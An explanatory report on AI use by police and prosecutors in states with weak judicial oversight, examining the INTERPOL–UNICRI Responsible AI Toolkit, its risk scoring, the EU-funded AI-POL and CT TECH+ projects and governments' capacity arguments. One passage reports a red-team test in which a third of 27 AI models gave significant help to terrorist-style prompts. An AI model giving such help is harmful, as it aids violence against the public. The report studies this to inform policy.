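# AI for police and prosecutors where courts are weak: international guidance, documented abuse and the effect of responsible-use rules

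## The tools, the checks and the bodies that promote AI to police

Police and prosecutors use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast where crime will happen, identify people from their faces, search seized phones and draft paperwork. Several international bodies help them adopt it. Two of the most active are INTERPOL, through which the police of almost 200 countries exchange information, and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) in Turin. The European Union pays for much of their work on AI. Some forces that receive this help operate in states where judges, regulators and parliaments can do little to stop misuse, and people who work on policing and human rights disagree about whether the help is wise.

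### What the tools do

Place-based prediction software ranks locations by the crime expected there. A typical system divides a city into small squares and uses the dates and places of past offences in police records to score each square for the next shift. Commanders then send patrols to the highest-scoring squares. However, the records cover only the crimes that police learned of. Patrols find offences where commanders send them, the new entries raise the scores of the same squares, and commanders send patrols back. Researchers call this a feedback loop. It is probably weaker for burglary, which victims report whether or not a patrol is near, than for drug possession, which police mostly record when they go looking for it.

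Person-based prediction scores individuals on their supposed likelihood of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one. The scores are usually based on past arrests, age and known associates, and may be used to produce a list of people for officers to visit, watch or stop. An error affects a named person, who seldom knows that the list exists.

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers and measures how similar two such strings are. The operator sets a threshold, and the software reports any pair above it as a match. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as cameras film them. Even a low error rate matters when the crowd is large. Suppose 100,000 people walk past, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the software finds nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. Officers get nine correct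 alerts and about a hundred wrong ones, so if they stop everyone flagged, about eleven in twelve stops will be of the wrong person. Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image, such as a still from a shop camera, with a database after the event and returns a ranked list of candidates. A database of millions will nearly always contain somebody who resembles the suspect, even if the suspect is not in it, and an investigator who takes the top name as the answer may look only for evidence that supports it.

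Data-fusion platforms combine records that agencies used to keep apart, such as number-plate readings, arrest files, phone records and border crossings, so that one search on a name finds them all. A record that an agency lawfully collected for one purpose can then be used for other purposes. Phone extraction tools copy the contents of a seized handset, often including deleted messages and location history, and AI software then sorts the photographs and transcribes the voice notes. Language models can draft a police report from an officer's body-camera audio, translate interviews, or summarise a case file for a prosecutor. They can also insert a fluent sentence that no witness spoke into a report that a court will read as the officer's own account.

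Some uses are much less contentious. INTERPOL counts identifying exploited children and running emergency call centres among AI's successes. Software that sorts abusive images also spares investigators from looking at all of them.

### Five checks, and what happens without them

States with strong oversight restrain police in five main ways, though few apply all five to every tool. The earliest is prior approval by a judge. Before police search a phone or track someone's movements, an independent judge considers the grounds for suspicion, whether a milder measure would do, and how far the search may reach. Without this check, the officer who wants the data decides whether to take it.

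The prosecutor must later disclose to the defence how the police identified the accused. For a face search, that would mean the image used, the match score and the other candidates on the list. Without this disclosure, a defence lawyer cannot contest a match that is missing from the case file. Courts may also exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully. Where courts admit it anyway, an illegal search can still lead to a conviction, and the police lose nothing by searching without a judge's approval.

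A person the police wrongly targeted needs a remedy, whether release, compensation, or removal from the watchlist. Otherwise the mistake stays in the database and can lead the police to stop them again.

The remaining check is an independent regulator, such as a data protection authority or a police inspectorate, that can examine a system and order a halt without waiting for a complaint. It matters most for tools that never produce courtroom evidence. When a place-based prediction sends a patrol down a street, ordinarily no judge approves the decision or examines it at trial. The same is true of a face scan that ends without an arrest. Without a regulator, nobody outside the police reviews these uses.

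The checks also depend on one another. People cannot seek a remedy for being listed if the police never tell them, and a rule against unlawful evidence does little if the defence does not learn how the police got the evidence.

Weak oversight means that no body independent of the police can reliably authorise, inspect, stop or remedy a police use of AI. A state with a warrant law and a data protection act can still meet this definition if its judges approve whatever the police request or its regulator cannot enter a police building.

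### What rule-of-law scores show

No widely used index measures these five checks for police AI. The nearest substitute is the Rule of Law Index from the World Justice Project, a non-profit that scores countries each year from 0 to 1. The index combines 44 indicators in eight groups, according to *WJP 2025 Index Shows Sharp Acceleration of Global Rule-of-Law Decline* in the European criminal law journal eucrim. The groups are constraints on government powers, civil justice, criminal justice, corruption, openness in government, basic rights, security and the enforcement of regulations. The data come from surveys of households and legal experts, so the scores reflect people's "perceptions and experiences" of the law, according to the World Justice Project's *Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025). In the 2025 edition, Denmark scored 0.90 and Venezuela 0.26, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus moves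 up a place to 30th in world rule of law* (2025).

The 2026 edition came out on 21 October, according to LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026). The relevant countries are the five in AI-POL, an EU-funded project through which INTERPOL and UNICRI help police in Brazil, India, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Oman to adopt AI. Kazakhstan's 2026 figures come from Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Ranks 41st Worldwide for Public Order and Security, Global Index Shows* (2026). The 2025 figures for Brazil come from the World Justice Project's *Brazil* (2025), those for India from a World Justice Project (2025) press release, and those for Nigeria from Intelpoint's *Rwanda leads Africa's rule of law rankings*. Oman appears to have no score. All ranks are out of 143 countries and jurisdictions.

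| Country | Edition | Overall score | Overall rank | Rank, constraints on government powers | Rank, criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2026 | 0.53 | 67 | 102 | 69 |
| Brazil | 2025 | 0.50 | 78 | 74 | 111 |
| India | 2025 | – | 86 | 62 | 89 |
| Nigeria | 2025 | 0.41 | 120 | – | – |
| Oman | none | – | – | – | – |

The overall rank is a poor guide to how well a state can restrain its police. Kazakhstan ranks highest of the four, partly because it is 41st for order and security, which covers crime and civil conflict. It ranks 102nd on constraints on government powers, the factor closest to oversight. India does fairly well on constraints but ranks 114th for civil justice, and a person wrongly placed on a watchlist might have to sue in a civil court. Brazil's weak point is criminal justice, where it scores only 0.33.

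Even the criminal justice score in the World Justice Project's *Índice WJP do Estado de Direito* (2023) needs some care. Four of its seven indicators concern fairness: impartiality, freedom from corruption, freedom from improper government influence, and due process for the accused. The other three concern results, such as whether police investigate crimes effectively. A police force could therefore raise its country's score by solving more crimes, even if supervision of the force did not improve.

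These differences affect what kind of help makes sense. Requiring a judge to approve each face search does little where courts seldom restrain the government, and a right to compensation is of little use where lawsuits take many years.

### How INTERPOL and UNICRI came to promote police AI

UNICRI began working with INTERPOL on AI in 2017, according to its *AI-POL* page. The two bodies held their first global meeting on AI for law enforcement in 2018 and published a report on it in 2019. They held a second meeting in Singapore in July 2019. *Towards Responsible AI Innovation* (McCarthy and Eira, 2020), written for both organisations, describes the discussions there.

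They give two main reasons for the effort. Criminals were already using AI, and police were running pilots and asking for guidance. In 2019, for example, fraudsters in the United Kingdom imitated the voice of an energy company's chief executive and persuaded another executive to transfer a large sum. In the foreword, Anita Hazenberg of INTERPOL and Irakli Beridze of UNICRI treated adoption as settled, writing that the question was "not if law enforcement should use AI" but how. They also warned of possibly irreparable damage to human rights and stated that neither organisation was endorsing any specific use. The report's four national examples came from Australia, Germany, Japan and Norway, all countries with strong courts.

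McCarthy and Eira's report also proposed a practical toolkit for police. INTERPOL and UNICRI published it in June 2023, with EU funding, as the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement (the Toolkit). It contains seven resources and a user guide on adopting AI in line with human rights and policing principles. It is meant mainly for police staff, and secondarily for judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. By then INTERPOL had become more openly supportive of AI. On its page about the Toolkit, it writes that it "embraces and encourages the use of AI in law enforcement work", while committing itself to responsible use.

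The argument that police need AI because criminals use it has grown since. For the UN's police cooperation day in 2025, INTERPOL's *2025 Theme* (2025) cited deepfake impersonation and AI-enhanced fraud as reasons for police to innovate. INTERPOL (2026) reported in December that its General Assembly, with delegates from some 160 countries, had adopted a resolution on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism. Prosecutors have also backed police use of AI. Rafaela Ferreira reported on the website of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, that the heads of prosecution of nine of its countries, including Brazil and India, had approved a declaration in favour of AI in law enforcement. They hoped AI would speed up investigations and court proceedings.

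### AI-POL

AI-POL is the successor to the Toolkit. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-POL* factsheet, dated June 2025, describes plans for workshops and a training course for police leaders, assessments of each agency's readiness for AI, national workshops on AI in counter-terrorism, a public campaign, and two pilot schemes on transparency and public trust. UNICRI adds two guidance documents, on generative AI and on counter-terrorism.

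The first leadership workshop took place alongside the fifth global meeting on AI for law enforcement, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *Opening Ceremony at the 5th Global Meeting on AI for Law Enforcement* (2026). The meeting ran from 26 to 28 August 2025 in Curitiba. UNICRI's *5th Global Meeting on Artificial Intelligence for Law Enforcement* (2025) lists Brazil's Federal Police as a co-organiser, so one of the five recipients was also a host. In April 2026 UNICRI released a report on transparency and public trust in police AI, the same topic as the planned pilots.

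Progress beyond that is hard to judge from outside. The EU and UNICRI give no budget or closing date on their project pages. The EU lists gains in awareness, insight and leadership capacity as results, but none of these would show whether a force had rejected a harmful system or stopped using one.

### CT TECH+

CT TECH+ is an EU-funded project that trains police to use new technologies, including AI, against terrorism. INTERPOL runs it with the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT). Its predecessor, CT TECH, ran from January 2022 to June 2024 and, according to UNOCT's *CT TECH+ Initiative*, improved the skills of officials from 34 states, including in facial recognition. CT TECH+ works with nine states: Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Iraq, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Kenya, the Philippines and Uzbekistan had already received tailored help under CT TECH.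 Nigeria is also in AI-POL, so the two projects together cover 13 states.

The EU Global Threats programme gives CTTECH+ a budget of €4.5 million and a term from 1 July 2024 to 31 March 2027, which leaves under four months as of early December 2026. Ghana, Iraq, Nigeria and Uzbekistan get support in revising their counter-terrorism strategies, according to UNOCT's *CTTECH+ successfully kicked off in 9 Partner States*. Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Iraq and Nigeria take part in a review of what their police can do with new technology. Officers from the nine states take courses in open-source intelligence (gathering information from public sources), the darknet, cryptocurrency tracing and AI.

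The EU programme reports that it has trained 236 officers, about two thirds of its target of 360 investigators, or 40 per state. One of its human rights targets is for each state to act on two recommendations from the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism. The programme has not published how many states have done so.

According to the same programme, "robust regulations, oversight, and ethical guidelines must be in place" to prevent misuse. But neither CT TECH+ nor AI-POL lists training for judges or support for a regulator among its activities. Both work mainly with the police and the ministries above them, and leave outside checks largely unchanged.

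Defenders of this approach argue that police will buy AI anyway and should have guidance when they do. Many governments put building skills and equipment first and expect good practice to follow from competence. Human rights organisations mostly want binding limits in force before any help arrives. The dispute is over whether outsiders should help police under weak oversight to adopt AI, and on what terms.

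## The case for guidance, and what the Toolkit asks of police

The argument for guidance begins with the fact that police are not waiting for it. According to INTERPOL and UNICRI's *README File* (2024), the user guide to the Toolkit, forces in many parts of the world already develop, buy and use AI, and many now depend on it. If an outside body declines to help, a force will still buy facial recognition and work from the vendor's manual.

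Many police forces seem to have little guidance besides the Toolkit, though the README gives no count of forces without guidance. The idea for the Toolkit came from the 2018 global meeting, where police representatives said they found it hard to make sure they were using AI responsibly.

Human rights treaties give police little guidance on AI. Every state has ratified at least one of the nine core treaties, according to INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Introduction to Responsible AI Innovation* (2024). But when the two bodies revised the Toolkit in February 2024, no international or regional treaty dealt specifically with AI's effect on human rights. Treaties also bind governments, and an officer choosing software will rarely read one. The Toolkit puts the same duties in terms that officers already use. For instance, INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) notes that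 police apply the tests of necessity and proportionality whenever they decide to use force.

The EU has its own reason to pay for the Toolkit, which can spread some EU ideas to police whom EU law does not bind, such as those in Nigeria and Oman. In a foreword to the README, UNICRI's director, Antonia Maria De Meo, listed the Toolkit, the EU's data protection regulation and its then proposed AI Act as signs of Europe's commitment to responsible AI. The Principles draw on ethics guidelines from an EU expert group and on an accountability framework from Europol, the EU's police agency.

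Perhaps the best case for the Toolkit is that it could help people inside police forces raise objections. A police lawyer who doubts that a purchase is lawful has little standing against a chief who wants it. With the Toolkit, the lawyer can point to advice from INTERPOL, which the chief may respect more than a human rights group or a foreign court. This requires no judge or regulator, but it does require a lawyer willing to object and a chief willing to listen.

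### Drafting and testing

To write the Toolkit, INTERPOL and UNICRI convened 56 experts from the police, universities, companies and civil society in over 30 countries, who met online six times. The two organisations also consulted human rights representatives, criminal justice practitioners and technology suppliers, and more than 30 reviewers then commented on the draft. Police agencies from 15 countries tested the Toolkit after its first release, and INTERPOL announced the revised version on 6 March 2024 in *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (2024).

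The breadth of the drafting is a strength. The trial is weaker evidence, because the agencies had answered a call for volunteers and were probably more interested in responsible use than most. The README does not name the countries involved. The agencies' feedback went into improving the documents, so the trial could show whether police found the Toolkit usable, but not whether any force dropped or changed a system because of it.

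### Seven documents and the order of use

Readers can use any of the seven documents separately, but INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that everyone start with the Introduction, which explains basic terms and the risks of AI in policing, and the Principles, which form the basis for the rest. The *Technical Reference Book* (2024) explains how the software works in more detail for readers who need it.

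Next, the chief and senior managers examine the force itself by completing the Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire. To help them, they use the *Organizational Roadmap* (2024), a guide to the staff, skills and procedures a force needs before it adopts AI.

A project team then fills in the *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) for a particular system as early as possible and repeats it from time to time. The team also works through the exercises in the *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024) at each stage, from planning through development or purchase to daily use.

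INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend applying the whole Toolkit if a system serves a core police function such as investigating crime, if the questionnaire shows a risk above low, or if a low-risk system might still affect human rights. These criteria cover nearly every use that worries critics, but not a tool such as an email spam filter.

### The five core principles

The Principles are lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Each comes with more specific "instrumental" principles, and lawfulness also underlies the other four.

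Lawfulness means following national law and respecting human rights. Minimisation of harm covers accuracy, security, cost and the well-being of the public. INTERPOL and UNICRI chose this wording over "do no harm" because they think police can sometimes justify a harm. They want independent testing before purchase and monitoring afterwards, and they warn that a vendor's accuracy figure can mislead. Some facial recognition systems score above 99 per cent on good images but below 80 per cent on side views or poor webcam pictures.

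Human autonomy includes privacy, human control over decisions, and openness towards the people affected. A suspect should be able to find out which AI systems police used in the investigation. Fairness includes removing bias from the data and letting people contest decisions and receive compensation for harmful ones. Good governance mostly means keeping records. For each use, the force should log the input, the model and settings, the output, the date and the user's name.

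A force may trade the instrumental principles against one another, for example by accepting a less explainable system because it is more accurate, as long as it records the decision. It may not trade away a core principle. However, officials may disagree about whether a decision gives up a core principle or is an ordinary trade-off, and the force itself decides which it is.

### The five-step test

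Lawfulness is the principle with the most exact procedure. The Principles illustrate that procedure with a police unit that wants software to scan devices seized in child abuse investigations and flag conversations that may contain evidence.

The unit first lists the rights that the software may interfere with. The obvious one is the privacy of everyone who exchanged messages with the suspect, including the victims. For this step the unit should carry out a human rights impact assessment, a written study of whose rights the system may affect and how.

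It then looks for a legal basis. INTERPOL and UNICRI write that if the law does not clearly provide one, the system "should not be procured or deployed". This is the firmest instruction in the Principles, although it appears in an example. The general text also requires a legal basis for any interference with rights, and the Introduction adds that the law must be public, clear and precise enough for people to know when police may act.

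In the third step, the unit checks that its goal is legitimate. Protecting children and finding offenders faster qualify, but speculative searching and buying the software merely to test it in the field do not. Next, the unit has to establish that it needs the software to reach that goal, and check again as the case proceeds. Once the investigation closes, officers should stop scanning the devices.

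The unit assesses proportionality last. It checks whether another product or method would intrude less, then weighs the remaining intrusion against the goal. INTERPOL and UNICRI give the example of a system that collects the names of suspects, their contacts and possible child victims but stores them insecurely, so that using it might endanger people more than going without it.

In a state with weak oversight, the second step matters most. A ministry can supply a legal basis by issuing a decree, and the Toolkit's test would then depend on whether the decree is clear enough and meets international standards. A constitutional court might strike down a vague decree. Where no court will, that judgment is left to legal experts whom the police force itself has hired or consulted.

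### A committee inside the agency

The main standing body that INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend is a responsible AI innovation oversight committee, which the police chief sets up "within the agency". Its members should know about ethics, law and public engagement. The committee carries out impact assessments and follows each system from planning to use. It should also look at whether vulnerable groups already distrust the police and recommend what to do about it.

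The committee should be independent and may include outside experts, which INTERPOL and UNICRI advise. But a force may adapt an existing internal ethics body instead, and an existing ethics officer could take the lead. A small force may give the whole job to one person, though INTERPOL and UNICRI warn that no individual has all the expertise.

The Roadmap describes the committee as the "lead advisor" on ethics and human rights and lists no power to halt a system, so a police chief can presumably ignore its advice. This may not matter much in a country with active courts, since the committee catches some bad ideas early and judges may catch others later. Where oversight is weak, even a force with an exemplary committee may have no outside body able to stop it.

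INTERPOL and UNICRI also tell chiefs to "prepare to back down". A force should set measures of success before it starts, keep checking them, and have procedures ready to pause, adjust or withdraw a system that falls short. Public opposition or a change in the law may also be reason to withdraw it. The Workbook adds that a force should end a project that turns out not to work, whatever it has already spent. This is good advice but hard to follow, because a chief who withdraws a system usually has to admit that buying it was a mistake.

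### How the risk score works

The Risk Assessment Questionnaire has 24 questions about what could go wrong, such as inaccurate results, biased training data or a lack of redress. For each one, the project team rates the likelihood from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) and the impact on people from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiplies the two. The force does not add the 24 results together, so a good score on energy use cannot cancel a bad one on discrimination.

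| Score | Level | What INTERPOL and UNICRI call for |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Low | Manage and reduce the risk where possible; the force may accept it, with continued monitoring |
| 4–6 | Medium | Active management and planning to reduce the risk |
| 8–12 | High | Immediate attention and robust measures to reduce the risk |
| 15–25 | Extreme | Urgent, comprehensive action, including redesigning or discontinuing the system |

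The gaps exist because no two whole numbers from 1 to 5 multiply to 7, 13 or 14. The measures should reduce any higher risk to low, the only level a force should accept. The team scores the system again after taking the measures.

Under these rules, a force cannot make a severe failure acceptable just by making it unlikely. If a team rates the impact of a failure as severe, a 4, then even a very unlikely failure scores 1 × 4 = 4, which is still medium. A catastrophic failure scores at least 5. Training, passwords and supervision mostly make failures less likely, so they are not enough on their own. The force must also reduce the consequences of a failure, for instance by collecting less data, or give the system up.

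Taken literally, this would stop many police uses of AI, since a wrongful arrest can easily count as severe. It also gives a team that wants to keep its system a strong reason to record a 3 instead.

### An invented example: cameras at a march

In this invented case, a police force plans to use live facial recognition at a march against fuel prices. Cameras will compare marchers' faces with a watchlist of 600 people. Forty are wanted on arrest warrants. Police detained the other 560 at earlier protests and released them without charge. No judge approves the watchlist. The police act allows "measures necessary for public order" and does not mention cameras or faces.

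The first question in the questionnaire is how likely the system is to lead to a breach of the law, and how serious the breach would be for people. The project officer thinks the police act covers the plan, so the officer rates a breach as unlikely, a 2. The worst result the officer expects is that police stop some people by mistake and let them go an hour later. Recovery is fairly easy, so the harm is moderate, a 3. The score is 2 × 3 = 6, a medium risk.

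An outside lawyer scores the same plan differently. The act is too vague to tell people that police may scan their faces at a march, so the lawyer rates a breach as likely, which scores 4. Police could use the matches to detain government critics, and others would stop attending marches. The questionnaire's definition of catastrophic includes widespread violation of laws or ethical norms, so the lawyer chooses that rating, which scores 5. The total is 4 × 5 = 20, an extreme risk.

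The two scorings call for different remedies. The project officer can brief the camera operators and issue a written order on when to stop someone. If this lowers the likelihood from 2 to 1, the score falls to 3 and the force may accept the risk, though the marchers would notice little change. On the lawyer's scoring, these measures cannot be enough, because even a likelihood of 1 leaves a score of 5. The force would also have to reduce the impact to 3, perhaps by cutting the watchlist to the forty people with warrants, deleting every other face immediately and agreeing not to keep a record of who marched. Otherwise it would have to leave the cameras off.

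The lawyer could object before any scoring. If the law gives no clear basis, the assessment stops at the second step of the lawfulness test, and according to a note in the questionnaire, the scores do not override the duty to obey the law. In the Principles, INTERPOL and UNICRI also advise limiting AI surveillance to cases where there is enough suspicion of crime and no less intrusive means would work, and most marchers are not suspected of anything. The passage on live facial recognition concerns "restricted places" and gives an airport and a train station as examples.

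The questionnaire has no rule for settling a disagreement between assessors, so someone still has to decide whether 6 or 20 goes into the file. The project officer should not have scored this question alone, because INTERPOL and UNICRI require consultation with legal experts and ask for a human rights impact assessment first. Those experts may be internal, however, and a police lawyer might agree with the 6. The result goes to the "risk owner", a person or unit inside the force with authority over the risk. In the Workbook, the project team proposes a response and a manager signs the decision.

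If the commander who wants the cameras is also the risk owner, the score of 6 will probably stand. A judge or regulator who later demanded both sheets could ask why the force set aside the score of 20. Without such a judge or regulator, the lawyer's sheet may never be seen outside the force.

### What the Toolkit leaves to others

The Toolkit is voluntary. In the README, INTERPOL and UNICRI write that it creates no binding obligations and does not weaken any that a force already has. The force completes every assessment itself, and the Toolkit lists outside audit only as an optional response to risk. Each document also carries a disclaimer of liability for how readers use it.

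The Toolkit leaves the rest to national law and assumes that judges, defence lawyers and regulators are already in place. The Workbook includes a question on whether the authorities must license or inspect the system. The questionnaire lists evidence being ruled inadmissible and lawsuits against officers among the possible consequences of breaking the law. The Principles include a promise of redress but leave national courts, legislatures and administrations to create complaint bodies. Where courts admit unlawful evidence and nobody sues the police, those consequences are small, and a team that assesses them honestly could reach a lower score than it would in a country with strong courts.

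The Workbook's exercise on misuse has a similar limit. The Workbook defines unauthorised use as use "without approval or official permission", and the exercise's questions concern intruders and malicious users. These are real dangers, since an officer may well look up a former partner. But when a minister orders police to track an opposition party, the use has official permission. If its members dared to, a team could still record this as misuse, which the Workbook defines more loosely as improper use.

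### Bans and predictive policing

The Toolkit does not list forbidden uses. The nearest things to a prohibition are the rule on legal basis and the advice that police avoid AI systems that act on their own decisions without human supervision, which INTERPOL and UNICRI describe in the Principles as "generally not recommended". A force may also discontinue a system because of an extreme risk score, but it can redesign the system instead.

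INTERPOL and UNICRI defend this approach in the README by arguing that nobody can determine a system's risk from the type of use alone, because risk depends on many circumstances. The same software can search a database for a missing child's face or a journalist's. A list of bans might block the first use and would need constant revision. The opposing argument is that oversight is one of those circumstances. If no one can check whether police are looking for the child or the journalist, it may be safer to forbid the search until someone can.

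INTERPOL and UNICRI take the same approach to predictive policing. In the Introduction, they explain that arrest records can carry past prejudice into forecasts and that inaccurate forecasts waste patrols. They also cite evidence that heavy policing of an area can raise tension and contribute to more crime. They suggest ways to improve the software and do not tell police to avoid it. It could be trained on data about victims as well as arrests, and forecasts of shootings could be based on where past shootings occurred. They say officers should treat the output as a probability and the force should tell the public about the system.

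The suggestion about data is sensible because it weakens the feedback loop, but it will help less where victims do not trust the police enough to report crimes. The passage also concerns forecasts for areas and gives no specific advice on software that scores named people.

The Toolkit defers to each state on legality. According to the Technical Reference Book, predictive policing "might be banned in some jurisdictions", and police must use it lawfully and responsibly. A police force in a country without a ban therefore gets a list of precautions.

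### Transparency, generative AI and counter-terrorism

UNICRI's April 2026 report on transparency and public trust, *Decoding Transparency*, gives longer advice on what police should tell the public. It came from a project with BI Norwegian Business School and had Norwegian research funding. Its researchers held 48 interviews with 52 experts from five regions, who worked mainly in policing, human rights, communications and the social sciences. They based the questions partly on an imagined AI system for monitoring crowds.

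UNICRI recommends that police disclose which AI systems they use, for what purpose and under what rules, starting before deployment. They should admit and correct mistakes, explain what they must keep secret and why, and include transparency clauses in contracts with suppliers. UNICRI also wants police to consult the communities a system is most likely to harm, and to be ready to change their plans in response. These recommendations go further than the Principles, under which informing the public usually means giving general information, such as the type of algorithm.

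The interviews show what experts think would build trust, but they do not test whether disclosure restrains a police force, and the interviewees were not a sample of the people whom police film. UNICRI acknowledges obstacles including police culture, secrecy, suppliers' restrictions and lack of money. It also cites a survey of about 34,000 people in 28 countries in which 70 per cent worried that leaders and institutions deliberately mislead them, and a police announcement will not reassure many of those people.

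UNICRI and INTERPOL's own public survey is more directly relevant. According to UNICRI's summary, people who trusted the authorities were more willing to accept police use of AI, and acceptance was higher with safeguards in place. Respondents considered human oversight and strong laws essential, and many had heard little about what their local police were doing. Police can inform the public themselves, but they cannot pass strong laws, so the survey gives some support to those who want binding limits first.

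The guides on generative AI and counter-terrorism planned under AI-POL do not appear among the resources on UNICRI's Toolkit page. The Toolkit deals with generative AI only briefly, and some of that advice needs care. One example in the Introduction is an undercover officer who uses a deepfake profile picture and machine-written posts to infiltrate a criminal network. It does not mention who should authorise the operation. A force that regards an opposition group as a criminal network could follow the example to infiltrate that group.

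The Technical Reference Book also suggests using AI to draft incident reports, case summaries and legal documents. Its list of problems includes poor coherence and bias but not invented facts.

### Does the Toolkit lend police legitimacy?

The most serious objection is that the Toolkit may help a force look responsible when nobody can make it behave responsibly. A police chief can announce that the force follows INTERPOL and UN guidance on AI, and a foreign donor, a supplier's compliance office or a parliamentary committee may then ask fewer questions. The chief has not lied, because the force completed the questionnaires, but no outsider has checked the answers, and the force can stop following the guidance the next day.

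INTERPOL and UNICRI's own findings strengthen this worry. If safeguards raise public acceptance, a police force gains by advertising them, whether or not they work. INTERPOL and UNICRI also write in the README that they designed the drafting process partly to foster "a broader acceptance of the use of AI in law enforcement". This may be harmless in a country with strong oversight, where courts and journalists can expose a force that does not live up to its claims, but elsewhere more acceptance may simply mean less resistance to surveillance.

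INTERPOL and UNICRI can reply that they endorse no one. Their disclaimers rule out endorsing any product or process, and UNICRI stresses that "national authorities retain full autonomy over their AI journey". Neither body had the power to approve or forbid a purchase. The Toolkit also gives critics a published standard. A lawyer or journalist can quote its rule on legal basis against a force that claims to follow the Toolkit, which is harder when the force has made no promises. UNICRI's transparency report adds that police earn trust through consistent conduct over time, so a false claim should eventually damage that trust.

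Part of this reply is convincing, because a public standard is useful to anyone free to invoke it, even if only the press can. But the point about autonomy also supports the objection, since a body that leaves every decision to the national authorities cannot correct a force that misuses the body's name. The README asks people who quote it to send in a copy of their publication but does not ask forces to send in their completed questionnaires, so INTERPOL and UNICRI would not learn from the Toolkit itself that a force had scored a protest system as medium.

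Certification would make the problem worse, because a force can display a certificate far more easily than it can explain a risk assessment. In a factsheet issued before the launch, INTERPOL and UNICRI (2023) planned to follow the Toolkit with "training and certification for law enforcement agencies". If the two bodies do issue certificates, the effect will depend largely on whether they inspect what a force has deployed and can withdraw its certificate.

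## The case governments make for building police AI capacity first

Many governments say their police lack computers, analysts and usable records, and they want help with those before anyone asks the Toolkit's questions, such as how a committee would review a face search. These governments made this case at two UN gatherings in New York in mid-2026. Counter-Terrorism Week ran from 26 June to 2 July, according to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *2026 Counter-Terrorism Week* (2026), and the UN Chiefs of Police Summit followed on 7 and 8 July.

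### The threat they describe

India, Japan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the EU hosted an event on AI during Counter-Terrorism Week. According to the United Nations transcript, the EU's counter-terrorism envoy gave the most concrete examples of terrorist use. Europol had warned in 2024 that Islamic State supporters were making propaganda with generative AI, including a recruitment poster and a picture of a kitten in an explosive belt. The envoy said one person with hardly any technical skill could now produce in minutes what had once needed a whole propaganda cell. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism said his group had tested 27 AI models with prompts a terrorist might write and received significant help in a third of cases. The test measured the help models offer, and terrorists may have used much less of it.

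At the summit, INTERPOL's president, Lucas Philippe, talked mostly about organised crime. Criminals are "not waiting for regulation", he said, according to the United Nations transcript. He estimated that about 80 per cent of them already use AI in some of their work, and that fraud with AI earns 4.5 times as much as older methods. He gave no source for either figure, and the first is hard to credit because nobody can reliably survey criminals. He was more persuasive when he described how fraudsters clone a voice from a few seconds of audio and how scam centres use AI to adjust their scripts as the victim reacts. Philippe concluded that police face a risk whether or not they adopt AI, and that "the less risky is to try".

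These threats justify some tools much better than others. The speakers mostly described propaganda, recruitment and fraud. Gangs send people forged legal notices in the name of India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the agency that takes part in AI-POL, so the CBI put software on its website that checks whether a notice is genuine. Facial recognition at a march would do nothing about forged notices or posters. Yet a UNOCT official at the New York event listed predictive policing and "enhanced mass surveillance" among the opportunities of AI. She then warned that badly governed systems could violate privacy and damage democracy.

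### Few officers and slow courts

Police chiefs from poorer countries spoke more about what they lack than about the threat. Malawi's inspector general told the summit that "the digital divide must not become a policing divide", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. Malawi asked the UN for a programme to help police acquire technology and for more training in AI and digital forensics before officers join peacekeeping missions. Nigeria's inspector general, whose force serves more than 230 million people, said the benefits must not be confined to technologically advanced nations. The EU's envoy argued that richer countries should care too, because a gap in one region's policing leaves other regions exposed.

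The gain could be largest where police are few, as an invented example shows. Suppose a unit of ten detectives receives 500 seized phones a year, and reading each one by hand takes two working days. That takes up 1,000 of the unit's roughly 2,200 working days. If transcription and search software cuts the job to half a day per phone, the unit gets 750 days back, equal to more than three extra detectives. A poor force often cannot hire three more people as a rich one could, and the victims whose cases it drops can seldom pay for a private investigator. Philippe likewise said that AI's great contribution is to give investigators time back.

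Slow courts strengthen this argument in some ways and weaken it in others. Where a murder trial takes years, witnesses forget or move away, and a well-organised file that software helped to assemble in the first month may save the case. But the software speeds up police work, not the courts. If officers arrest more people and the courts hear no more cases, more people wait in prison for a trial. Mistakes also do more harm, because someone arrested on a wrong face match may see a judge the next day in one country but wait months in another. The argument for building capacity is therefore stronger for tools that help with existing investigations, such as translation, than for tools that pick out new suspects.

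Imported software may also work worst where police need it most. Amit Vasava, a CBI superintendent, told the New York event that Hindi, India's most widely spoken language, makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the text on the internet. India has 22 official languages, and people switch between them mid-conversation. A language model that learned mainly from English may misread a witness statement, and a detective with hundreds of phones to examine is unlikely to notice the mistake.

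### What AI-POL and CT TECH+ reported

The fullest public account so far of the two EU-funded projects came from the same event. Four of the five AI-POL agencies had completed the Toolkit's readiness assessment. The Nigeria Police Force had gone furthest, and UNICRI had already presented the findings to the force's inspector general. UNICRI's Odhran McCarthy said he could not disclose them, and would say only that the force was at a "foundational" stage in innovation and a "transitional" one in its knowledge of responsible AI. The Toolkit recommends openness with the public, but Nigerian legislators and journalists have not seen the assessment and so cannot use it.

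McCarthy had explained the thinking behind these assessments in *UNICRI* (2025), an interview with the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Asked how Azerbaijan could make its AI comply with human rights standards, he recommended an early and honest self-assessment involving the legal, personnel, ethics and public information offices, all of which are inside the agency being assessed. He also hoped to bring Azerbaijan into later phases of the work.

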